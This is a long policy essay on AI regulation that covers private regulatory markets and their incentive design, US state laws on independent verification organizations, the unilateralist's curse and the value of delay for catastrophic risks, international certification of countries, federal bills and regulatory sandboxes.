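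The legal scholar Kevin Frazier gives companies a different role, arguing that they can run better-documented experiments than small states. His argument has some merit, because a developer with millions of users can randomly assign them to different safeguards and record what happens to each group. A small state that passes an AI law gets one result with no comparison group, and may have few staff to study it.

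But the developer also chooses what to measure and can keep embarrassing results to itself. It cannot test rules it has no power to make, such as who must pay when a product injures someone. A private regulator with several clients might make company experiments more useful by having all its clients run the same trial and publishing the results.

### How to pay a private regulator

A private regulator depends on fees from the companies it oversees, and those companies may prefer one that finds nothing wrong. The government could add public money to reward good work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to show that the obvious way of doing this fails.

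The model has a government, private regulators and AI companies. The government decides how to pay the regulators. Each regulator then chooses whether to spend money on good tools and staff. The companies see their regulator's choice before deciding whether to develop AI safely. A company can choose to be safe always, never, or only when its regulator has invested in good tools and staff.

Companies are tempted to be unsafe because they are racing each other. In Bova and colleagues' main example, the winner's prize is worth 100 for each unit of time that safe development takes. If two rivals are both safe, each can expect about 50. A company that skips precautions works 1.5 times as fast, so it beats a safe rival and earns at a rate of 150, but has a 60% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. Its expected gain is 0.4 × 150, or 60, which is better than 50. If both companies skip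 precautions, each can expect only 30. (These figures leave out the cost of precautions, which is just 1, and a small short-term benefit.)

A good regulator changes this calculation by catching an unsafe company 60% of the time and slowing it to half the speed of a safe one. A company that is caught still has a one-in-three chance of winning. The expected gain from cheating against a safe rival is then (0.4 × 60) + (0.6 × 33), or about 44. That is less than the 50 a company can expect from being safe, so both companies are better off being safe. A poor regulator never catches anyone, so companies under it go back to cutting corners.

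The government therefore wants regulators to be good, but being good costs a regulator 1 more than being poor. Suppose the government has 1.2 to spend on each regulator. It could offer a *bounty*, which it pays only when the regulator catches unsafe companies. Or it could pay the regulator by default and take the money back if the regulator misses unsafe conduct, which Bova and colleagues call a *vigilant incentive*. The table shows the regulator's profit in each case.

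| What the companies do | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant incentive, good regulator | Vigilant incentive, poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The bounty fails completely when companies adjust to their regulator. A good regulator deters its clients from misbehaving, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the money it spent on regulating well. A bigger bounty, even one of 1,000, wouldn't help because there would still be nobody to catch. Regulators learn to stop investing, and companies learn that they can cut corners.

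With the vigilant incentive, a good regulator receives 1.2, spends 1 and keeps 0.2. A poor regulator has to return the money if it lets an unsafe company through. The incentive works only if the payment exceeds *c*/(1 − *p*²), where *c* is the extra cost of being good and *p* is a poor regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. *p* is squared because the regulator oversees two rivals and keeps the money only if it catches both. If poor regulators never catch anyone, the payment must exceed 1. If they catch half of all unsafe companies, it must exceed 1.33, because they will sometimes keep the money by luck.

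The vigilant incentive has weaknesses too. When companies are safe whatever the regulator does, a poor regulator collects 1.2 for doing nothing. Regulators then put in less effort, and unsafe conduct can return. When companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, a good regulator catches both rivals only 36% of the time and loses money on average, so it stops trying. A payment above about 2.8 would give it a reason to continue.

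Bova and colleagues don't think the government should always pay that much. Some AI projects carry so little risk that society would prefer companies to hurry, and a determined regulator would slow those down too. For the same reason, the regulatory market does better than direct government regulation in their model when the size of the risks is unknown. A government regulator with the same detection rate deters more unsafe conduct but also holds back more projects that were worth the risk.

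That advantage matters less when an accident would mostly hurt outsiders. Bova and colleagues find that once such harm is large enough, needless delay is no longer an important concern. So for the most serious risks, their model gives little reason to prefer private regulators to a government agency that could catch as many violations. Private regulators might still be better at catching violations, but they don't test this, because their model gives both the same detection rate.

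The results depend on several other assumptions. Companies can see how good a regulator is before choosing how to behave. The government can force every company to have a regulator, and regulators don't collude with their clients. Everyone learns by copying whoever is doing better, which fits a large market better than a handful of giant AI developers. In the basic version, a disaster hurts only the company that caused it.

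The most demanding assumption is that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something. Suppose it finds out only with probability *q*, and companies are safe only under a good regulator. With a payment of *g*, a good regulator makes *g* − 1, while a poor one makes *g*(1 − *q*) on average. Being good is more profitable only if *g* is greater than 1/*q*. If the government discovers half of the misses, it must pay more than 2, and if it discovers a tenth of them, it must pay more than 10. A payment of 1.2 is enough only if the government discovers more than 83% of them. That may be possible for car crashes, but it would be hard to achieve for weaknesses in a frontier model that nobody has exploited yet.

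### Where private oversight has failed

Hadfield and Clark give two warnings from recent history, the first about credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed investments that later collapsed. The banks selling the investments chose which agency to hire and paid its fees. Hadfield and Clark blame the failure on a lack of accountability, since the law shielded the agencies from liability for mistaken ratings and no part of government formally oversaw them.

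A regulatory market would add licences and audits. These might have helped with the credit rating agencies, because defaults are easy to count. But few borrowers defaulted while house prices were rising, so an auditor who checked the agencies' results in 2005 would probably have found little wrong. Private regulators of AI companies could likewise have excellent records until the first serious accident.

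The other warning is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. Hadfield and Clark describe the agency's oversight as grossly underfunded, which inspectors' reports had made clear before the crashes. Because Boeing was largely checking itself, the case is weak evidence about independent regulators that compete for clients. It is better evidence that a government can delegate so much work that it no longer notices when the work is going badly.

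The small number of AI developers adds another problem. Each private regulator needs several clients and must be able to lose some of them, or it has little reason to improve. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers couldn't support such a market. Even with six developers and three regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it about half its income. That would make it hard for a regulator to tell a client that its new model was too dangerous to release.

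The small number of frontier developers also weakens one of the scheme's main attractions. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government could watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. That would make oversight much easier for hiring software, which thousands of employers use. But there may be almost as many regulators as frontier developers, so the government might find it just as easy to examine the developers itself.

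Competition law could stop one regulator from dominating, and the government could limit each regulator's market share or make it easier for companies to switch regulators. But easier switching also helps companies leave strict regulators for lenient ones. Hadfield and Clark hope that regulators will report rival regulators that cheat. They might, although a regulator with a reputation for exposing problems could have trouble attracting clients.

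Another remedy is to change who pays. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems be required to hire independent evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill. Anthropic suggested paying them with government money or from a pooled fund, so that no evaluator would depend on a single developer. This would reduce developers' influence over evaluators, but it would also weaken the market, because someone other than the customers would have to decide which evaluators to fund.

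These remedies work only if officials have technical experts to judge the regulators and enough political support to revoke a licence. Hadfield and Clark accept that a regulatory market can't create the political will to regulate where it is missing. They also worry that legislators might respond to a well-publicised accident by dictating methods again, and that companies would then stop taking their private regulators seriously.

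### The first laws

By late 2026, three US states had passed laws on *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), outside bodies that a government designates to assess the risks of AI systems. None of the three had created a full regulatory market.

Virginia ordered only a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider whether anyone can measure the risks of AI systems, what other states were doing, how much a framework would cost and, if it favoured one, whether the state could license the organizations. A budget amendment, the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), provided $25,000 for the work.

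Connecticut enacted a broad AI law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). Under the law, the state's consumer protection department must run a pilot programme and may approve up to five organizations for it, according to a Connecticut General Assembly bill analysis (2026). A research institute will evaluate the results.

Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs and where Ball was a fellow, has described the pilot provisions of a second Connecticut bill with similar language. Companies would volunteer to have their products verified, and evidence that they had passed would give them some help if they were sued. The evaluators would also advise on reciprocity with other states, a form of mutual recognition. With up to five organizations and an outside evaluation, Connecticut could produce the first real comparison of rival private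 overseers if enough companies volunteer.

California's law, SB 813, drew the most attention. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of designating IVOs. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria, explain how to apply and decide how it will suspend or remove an IVO that performs badly. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

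An IVO may charge the developer it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the IVO must be free of the developer's control. These rules would stop a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but it could still hire a different IVO the following year.

SB 813 lacks the two most important parts of Hadfield and Clark's scheme. The state doesn't set a safety outcome that AI systems must achieve, and the law explicitly lets companies develop, deploy or operate AI systems in California without hiring an IVO.

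It will also produce limited evidence about which IVOs do good work. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency takes until its deadline to finish the criteria, the first reports may not arrive until 2029. The reports must summarise the IVO's methods and disclose changes in its governance and funding that bear on its independence, but they don't have to include the number of dangerous systems it caught or missed.

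Earlier versions offered companies much more in return for taking part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the bill back to a proposal about how long occupational therapists should keep their records. Legislators replaced that text with a plan for private certifiers under the state's attorney general. If a certified AI system injured someone, the developer could have used the certification as an *affirmative defence* to escape liability.

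An amendment weakened this to a *rebuttable presumption*. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Later drafts dropped the presumption too. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit that followed an identified standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A careful developer can still show the audit to a jury, but the audit doesn't prevent an injured person from winning.

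The change removed most of the bargain Ball proposed. This is good for people who might need to sue, because a weak certificate can't defeat their claims. But it also gives developers less reason to pay for an audit, especially one that might uncover problems they don't want on record.

Supporters and opponents made many of their arguments about a June 2026 draft, which would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that there were no reliable standards for who was qualified to test advanced AI. It also thought a standing body could update technical requirements before they became obsolete, which legislators seldom manage. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, liked the idea of the state setting goals and accredited experts checking whether AI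 systems met them.

The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a technology trade association, feared that California, Connecticut and Ohio would each define best practice differently and leave companies with conflicting demands. Legislators answered much of the Chamber's objection by removing the commission. TechNet's concern remains, although under the final law the agency should follow existing audit standards where practicable and accept audits companies have already done for similar purposes.

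Business groups had earlier opposed a related bill partly because, they said, the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". Legislators hesitate to require audits when there are few qualified auditors, but without a requirement, few people train as auditors. The committee's analysts thought this helped explain why several earlier Californian bills had lost their audit requirements. SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed at the same time, both address the supply of auditors, but neither guarantees them customers. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

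Other legislators have been more willing to create demand. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft federal bill that would make such developers hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. The IVO would check whether the developer had obeyed the law and whether its safety plan was adequate. A federal centre could revoke the licence of an IVO that broke the rules and refer problems found in the audits to the attorney general.

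## The case for common rules where harm could be catastrophic

A state that licenses a poor private regulator for hiring software can revoke the licence and try another. This works because almost everyone survives the mistake and can learn from it. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that our approach to existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, "cannot be one of trial-and-error". Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, quotes the remark but rejects most of the global controls proposed for AI.

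The argument also applies to catastrophes short of extinction. Humanity would survive an engineered epidemic that killed ten million people, and governments would learn a great deal from it, but most of the dead would have lived outside the country whose rules let it happen. Justice Brandeis defended state experiments on the condition that they put nobody else at risk, and that country's rules would fail this condition.

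A government may also have good selfish reasons to take the gamble. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's population can earn $5 billion by hosting a reckless AI developer, and the expected harm to the world is $100 billion. If the harm falls evenly on everyone, the country's share is $1 billion. On average, the country gains $4 billion, while the world as a whole loses $95 billion. Better information wouldn't change the decision, because the government already understands its own interests correctly.

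### How small chances of error add up

Governments that care about the whole world can still cause a disaster by deciding separately. Suppose each of *n* jurisdictions has a 5% chance of wrongly permitting a catastrophic activity, and their errors are independent. The chance that none of them makes this error is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Jurisdictions deciding separately | Chance that at least one permits the activity |
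|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Even if each of fifty regulators has only a 5% chance of wrongly allowing a dangerous activity, the chance that at least one will allow it is about 92%, assuming their errors are independent. If the harm spreads everywhere, one permissive jurisdiction is enough to expose everyone. More attempts at regulation improve the best rule that anyone finds, but protection against this kind of harm depends on the worst rule in force.

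*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and the most optimistic member decides for all of them. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm, imported about two dozen, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

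In Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone means well and nobody is biased towards optimism. Each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors are typically about 1 in size, one person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

National laws don't solve this problem when the harm crosses borders. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to their own country's law, the country with the most optimistic view of the activity will allow it.

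Governments could guard against the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, each of two people should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also argues that some kinds of decision-maker aren't subject to the curse. But a government that hopes to attract AI companies has little reason to hold back just because other governments are more worried.

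If five jurisdictions each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving an activity, the chance of a mistaken approval is about 23% when any one of them can go ahead alone, but only about 0.1% when approval requires a majority vote.

The 5% is an assumption, and *n* should be the number of places that could host the dangerous activity, which is much smaller than the number of governments in the world. Few countries have a frontier developer today, though the number could grow as the cost of building a given model falls.

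### When governments make the same mistake

Governments' errors aren't really independent, because officials read the same research and copy one another's laws. If all governments always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong approval would stay at 5% no matter how many governments there were.

An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose half of each jurisdiction's 5% risk of wrongly permitting the activity comes from a flawed safety test that they all use, and the rest from independent mistakes. The chance that at least one wrongly permits it is then about 25% with ten jurisdictions and 73% with fifty. Both figures are lower than if all errors were independent, but far above 5%.

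Shared errors also make common decisions less reliable. If each of five governments is wrong 5% of the time, a majority vote among them is wrong about 0.1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 5% of the time when they all trust the same flawed test. And if every government has approved the same dangerous model, no cautious country is left whose experience might reveal the error. An international body should therefore want its members to investigate a danger in different ways before they agree on a rule.

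Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If ten governments can each veto a valuable activity, and each has an independent 5% chance of vetoing it by mistake, there is a 40% chance that the world loses it. Bostrom and colleagues regard such vetoes as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and mention the UN Security Council as a frequent source of them.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own argument: history seems to have gone well for people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most officials with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this as a major concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The historical record also can't include the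 most serious failures, those that kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record them. Ellsberg's example is a good reason to let people challenge their governments, but it is weak evidence on whether one country should be free to risk a global epidemic.

### What waiting is worth

A government deciding whether to permit something irreversible can wait until it knows more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) helped develop the economic case for waiting. The standard example is a forest that a country could clear for farming. If the country keeps the forest for now, it can still clear it later, but if it clears the forest and then discovers that a valuable plant grew only there, it can't get the plant back. Economists call the value of what a government learns by delaying an irreversible decision *quasi-option value*.

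Suppose an AI activity has a 90% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, it yields no benefit and causes a permanent loss of 100. The government can allow it now, or wait one period and then decide.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act now | (0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 100) = 8 |
| Wait, learn the truth, act only if safe | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
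| Wait, learn nothing, then act | (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 100) = −1 |
| Act now, if the harm can be stopped at a cost of 5 | (0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 5) = 17.5 |

Waiting gives up the first period's benefit but avoids the loss, so it is worth 9, compared with 8 for acting now. If the harm is reversible and the government can stop the damage at a cost of 5, acting now is worth 17.5 and waiting is still worth 9. It can therefore make sense to try out rules for hiring software while delaying a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

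The third row shows that delay has no value of its own. A government that learns nothing while it waits faces the same gamble one period later, with less to gain. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* also says that waiting gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved.

Partial knowledge may not be enough either. Suppose safety tests during the waiting period would catch half of all dangerous activities and never raise a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 9 − (0.05 × 100), or 4, which is less than acting now. In this example, the tests would have to catch more than 90% of dangerous activities to make the delay worthwhile. That is a demanding standard for tests of frontier models, which often fail to predict how the models will behave in use.

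If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 100, acting now would be worth −82. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the government should refuse permission even without a good test. An activity may therefore be worth restricting either because it is a bad gamble on present evidence or because it is a good gamble that would become a better one after more research.

Waiting might achieve very little unless governments use the time to hire evaluators, pay for better tests and require developers to hand over information. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build this capacity now because they risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and missing their chance if they act too late.

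The OECD also describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that quasi-option value mattered much less than estimating ordinary costs and benefits correctly, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. The same may be true of AI. In the example above, the value of waiting is only 1, while raising the possible loss from 100 to 1,000 lowers the value of acting now by 90.

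### Should society adopt AI slowly?

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a flaw that eventually causes a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether the flaw exists, but each year without a disaster makes the flaw less likely.

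In the numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the flaw exists, and if it does, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the flaw exists has fallen to about 8%. When disaster strikes, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the annual damage in each is between one and five times the sector's output.

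The best policy is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then in others as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. And when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so waiting a few years sacrifices relatively little. In sectors where the possible damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

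Companies adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they ignore some of the harm to others. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy, so one of the most harmful uses might come first. A uniform tax can slow adoption but can't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting companies in low-risk sectors choose when to adopt the technology, while those in high-risk sectors wait. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no supervised trial.

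Their suggestion fits well with common rules for the gravest dangers and competition elsewhere. It is harder to apply to a frontier model that serves every sector, because a government would have to either control what the model can do for each user or hold back the whole model.

The 40 and 60 years depend heavily on the assumptions. The 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts' opinions. More importantly, the model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can spot many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread, but they accept that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk. If people can learn about the danger only by using AI, a long delay mostly postpones that learning. The model also has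 a single planner, so it can't show whether one country should wait when its rivals won't.

### What the critics say

A common rule can also cause disastrous harm that can't be undone. Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, gives the example of golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, and Broughel thinks countless people in poor countries died as a result. A ban on a frontier model might similarly delay a cure for a disease, and if the ban applied everywhere, people could not look to a more permissive country to see what they were missing.

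If a ban delays new treatments, some people will die waiting for them, but governments can later lift the ban and future patients would benefit. They can't recall a pathogen once it has been released. This difference favours caution when the possible catastrophe is much larger than the benefits lost each year. It gives much less support to a ban that no government expects to review.

Thierer, who wrote for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that delay in general deprives people of products, jobs and the chance to learn from experience. Thierer cites historians who think regulation had these effects on nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation in the United States.

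Strict rules may also move development to more dangerous places. Suppose a country's rules lower each AI project's chance of causing a disaster from 5% to 1%, but lead half of the projects to move to a country where the chance is 10%. The average chance rises to 5.5%. Broughel, of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, similarly worries that a pause would hold back careful developers and give an advantage to rogue states or terrorists. Both are strong objections to one country acting alone, but they are also reasons for a rule that covers every country where the projects might go.

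Thierer doubts that such a rule is possible, because countries won't give up AI capabilities that their adversaries are developing. Thierer counts the reduction in nuclear weapons, from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, as a success for international efforts, but thinks AI will be harder to control. Nuclear weapons are expensive and difficult to make, while code is easy to copy and researchers can work on ordinary computers. This argument is more convincing for finished models than for training new frontier models, which takes large data centres full of specialised chips. Governments have a better chance of controlling those data centres than of retrieving a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

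The critics also think people exaggerate catastrophic risks. Thierer calls this "threat inflation", and Broughel warns against *Pascal's mugging*, the use of a tiny chance of an enormous loss to justify any sacrifice. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so by this calculation removing the risk would justify a great deal of effort, even if someone had made up the probability.

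In the two-period example, if the chance of danger is 1% instead of 10%, acting now is worth 18.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. Waiting would be better only if the possible loss were above 990. People who agree about the mathematics can therefore disagree about whether to act now or wait, because they estimate the chance of danger or the possible loss differently.

Broughel responds by demanding evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. This is a good test for most regulation, but there are no records of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Regulators have to rely on evidence about the steps leading up to it, such as whether a model helps novices do laboratory work that they couldn't do before. The developers' inconclusive tests in 2025 are evidence that this danger is much more than a guess.

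Broughel also compares prevention with "resilience", which means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with problems as they arise. Resilience is the best choice in four of Broughel's eight scenarios, those in which highly capable AI is impossible, AI is harmless or prevention can't work. In the other four, Broughel says either approach might be better. Counting scenarios doesn't show that resilience should be the default, because the scenarios aren't equally likely or equally serious.

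Neither critic rejects strict rules altogether. Thierer accepts that some precaution may be necessary for autonomous weapons that could cause irreversible catastrophes. Broughel thinks governments could reasonably restrict access to AI software likely to give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens. They disagree with supporters of common rules mainly about how likely such dangers are and whether governments can do anything useful about them.

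The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay after they cause harm works better in many situations than restricting them beforehand. This approach preserves the chance to learn from using the technology, but the threat of paying is weak when the damage would far exceed what a company owns.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to give common rules some force without a world government. Countries would set up an international AI organization that certifies jurisdictions instead of individual companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to show that its regulators met agreed standards for overseeing AI developers. The proposal is modeled on international bodies that deal with aviation, shipping and money laundering.

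Certified countries could then refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. A country that might earn $5 billion by hosting a reckless developer would reconsider if it stood to lose $50 billion in exports. The threat addresses selfish governments as well as mistaken ones, because it makes a permissive country bear more of the cost of its decision.

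Trade restrictions work only if the certified countries buy enough of what the others sell, so a small club would have little influence over a large economy. Customs officers would also have trouble telling whether an engineer had used a forbidden model to design a car. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects and few companies make the best ones. The proposal covers only civilian AI and leaves out military projects that might be just as dangerous.

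In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Countries may find these broad principles easier to accept than trade restrictions, but a principle of human oversight won't stop a reckless project unless governments agree on what it requires and what happens to a country that ignores it.

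### Three bills in Congress

The United States could set a common minimum standard for its own states much sooner. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which was law on 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | How strict it would be |
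|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bipartisan bill with uniform national standards, intended to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But Hashim and colleagues report that neither the revised version nor the two newer proposals would displace stronger state laws. States could add to the federal rules but couldn't exempt developers from them.

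In the earlier calculation, any of fifty states could permit a catastrophic activity, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so wrongly, which made the chance of at least one mistake 92%. If a federal regulator with the same error rate also had to approve the activity, the chance would fall below 5%. This overstates the benefit, because most states will never host a frontier developer. A federal law also would not prevent mistakes in other countries.

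The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But a developer might lose control of a model, or a thief might steal it, before release, while only the company's staff are using it. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The center could require a given level of human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. This proposal comes closest to allowing time to learn. It also leaves the most room for the kind of mistake that worries Thierer and Broughel, because officials would have to decide how fast is too fast without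 a reliable way to measure the danger.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The draft had one Republican sponsor in December 2026, so its chances of passing were uncertain.

### One minimum, many methods

The choice of testers in these bills is a choice about how to protect people from a catastrophe. Countries could compete over such methods while agreeing on how much protection people should have.

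Suppose several countries adopt a common minimum rule that nobody, including the company that built it, may use a new frontier model until independent testers have tried hard to get meaningful help with a biological weapon and failed. One country could send government scientists into the company, another could license competing private testers, and a third could also require insurance. Each could demand more than the minimum, but none could attract developers by demanding less. Each jurisdiction would still set its own rules for hiring tools, medical chatbots and most other uses.

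The countries would then need to check whether their different methods gave the same protection. Each country's testers could attack a sample of models that the others had approved, just as a government could check its own licensed testers. If one country's private testers got dangerous answers from a model that another country's government scientists had passed, the second country would have to improve its method or copy the better one. Countries would have to trust each other with sensitive models and test results, which might limit such exchanges to allies at first.

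Members also need a way to correct the agreement. Requiring a large majority for changes is safer than requiring unanimity, which would let one government keep a bad rule in force for everyone. An automatic expiry date would make a mistaken ban easier to end, but a useful ban could then lapse while countries were arguing about something else. It might be better to require a vote every two or three years and keep the existing rule in force until enough countries agreed to replace it.

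## Do regulatory trials teach governments what works?

A regular vote on a rule improves it only if governments have learned something since the last vote. Sandboxes and pilot schemes should supply that knowledge. But a start-up can raise millions during a trial that teaches its regulator nothing, and a regulator can learn a great deal that legislators then ignore. Supporters of these trials often don't distinguish between companies doing well, regulators learning something, and the law getting better.

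### British finance

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened the best-known sandbox in 2016. In its *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017), the FCA counted 146 applications for the first two rounds. It accepted 50, and 41 of those firms ran a test. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round moved towards a wider launch.

That success rate proves little, because the FCA had turned away about two-thirds of the applicants and presumably kept the stronger ones. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. Because firms entered the sandbox at different times, the study could compare how a firm's fundraising changed after it entered with the change at firms outside. Entrants raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by half, for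 example from 20% to 30%. They were also more likely to survive and to patent inventions.

Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox lowered the cost of dealing with regulation and reassured investors who couldn't easily judge a new firm. This is good evidence that sandboxes help firms, but it is weak evidence of how they affect customers. Investors would have been just as pleased if the sandbox had cut costs by removing a protection that customers needed.

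The FCA learned some things by working closely with the firms, such as that several struggled to open a bank account, which no flexibility in its own rules could fix. But it didn't put similar customers under two different rules and compare the outcomes, which it would need to do to find out which rule was better.

### Chinese policy experiments

China's central government has tried out policies on a much larger scale. A ministry typically tests a policy in some localities, then decides whether to extend it nationwide. The government that runs the trial can also change the rule, so it can act on the results itself. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) examines 633 such experiments that ministries started between 1980 and 2020.

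Wang and Yang found that more than 80% of the experiments took place in localities that were more economically developed than the rest of the country. Local politicians also put extra effort and money into a policy during its trial, since success could help their careers. The central government didn't fully correct for these advantages. A trial was more likely to lead to a national policy if the test sites received an unrelated windfall from land sales.

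The error can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose a policy costs 4% of local income and raises income by 6% in rich areas but only 1% in poor ones, and half of all areas are rich. If nine out of ten test sites are rich, the average gain in the trial is 5.5%. Extra local effort during the trial adds another percentage point, so the ministry measures a 6.5% gain and extends the policy nationwide. The average gain across the country is only 3.5%, which is less than the policy costs.

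Choosing the sites at random would remove the bias towards rich areas, but local officials would still try harder during the trial than anyone would afterwards. China's experiments did change rules, but often because of results that were unlikely to be repeated in most of the country. Shenzhen's success as a special zone may be partly due to the same advantages.

### How Utah makes an exception

AI sandboxes are newer, and Utah's has produced some of the most detailed public evidence. The state created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, and Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets the office relax specific state rules for individual companies.

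A company first identifies the rule blocking it. It must then show that it has the skill and money it needs, that consumers could benefit substantially, and that it has a plan to limit the risks. Healthcare applicants submit a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, demonstrate the product and go through red teaming, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Outside clinicians review the plan. To approve it, the office also needs the signature of the head of the agency that enforces the rule.

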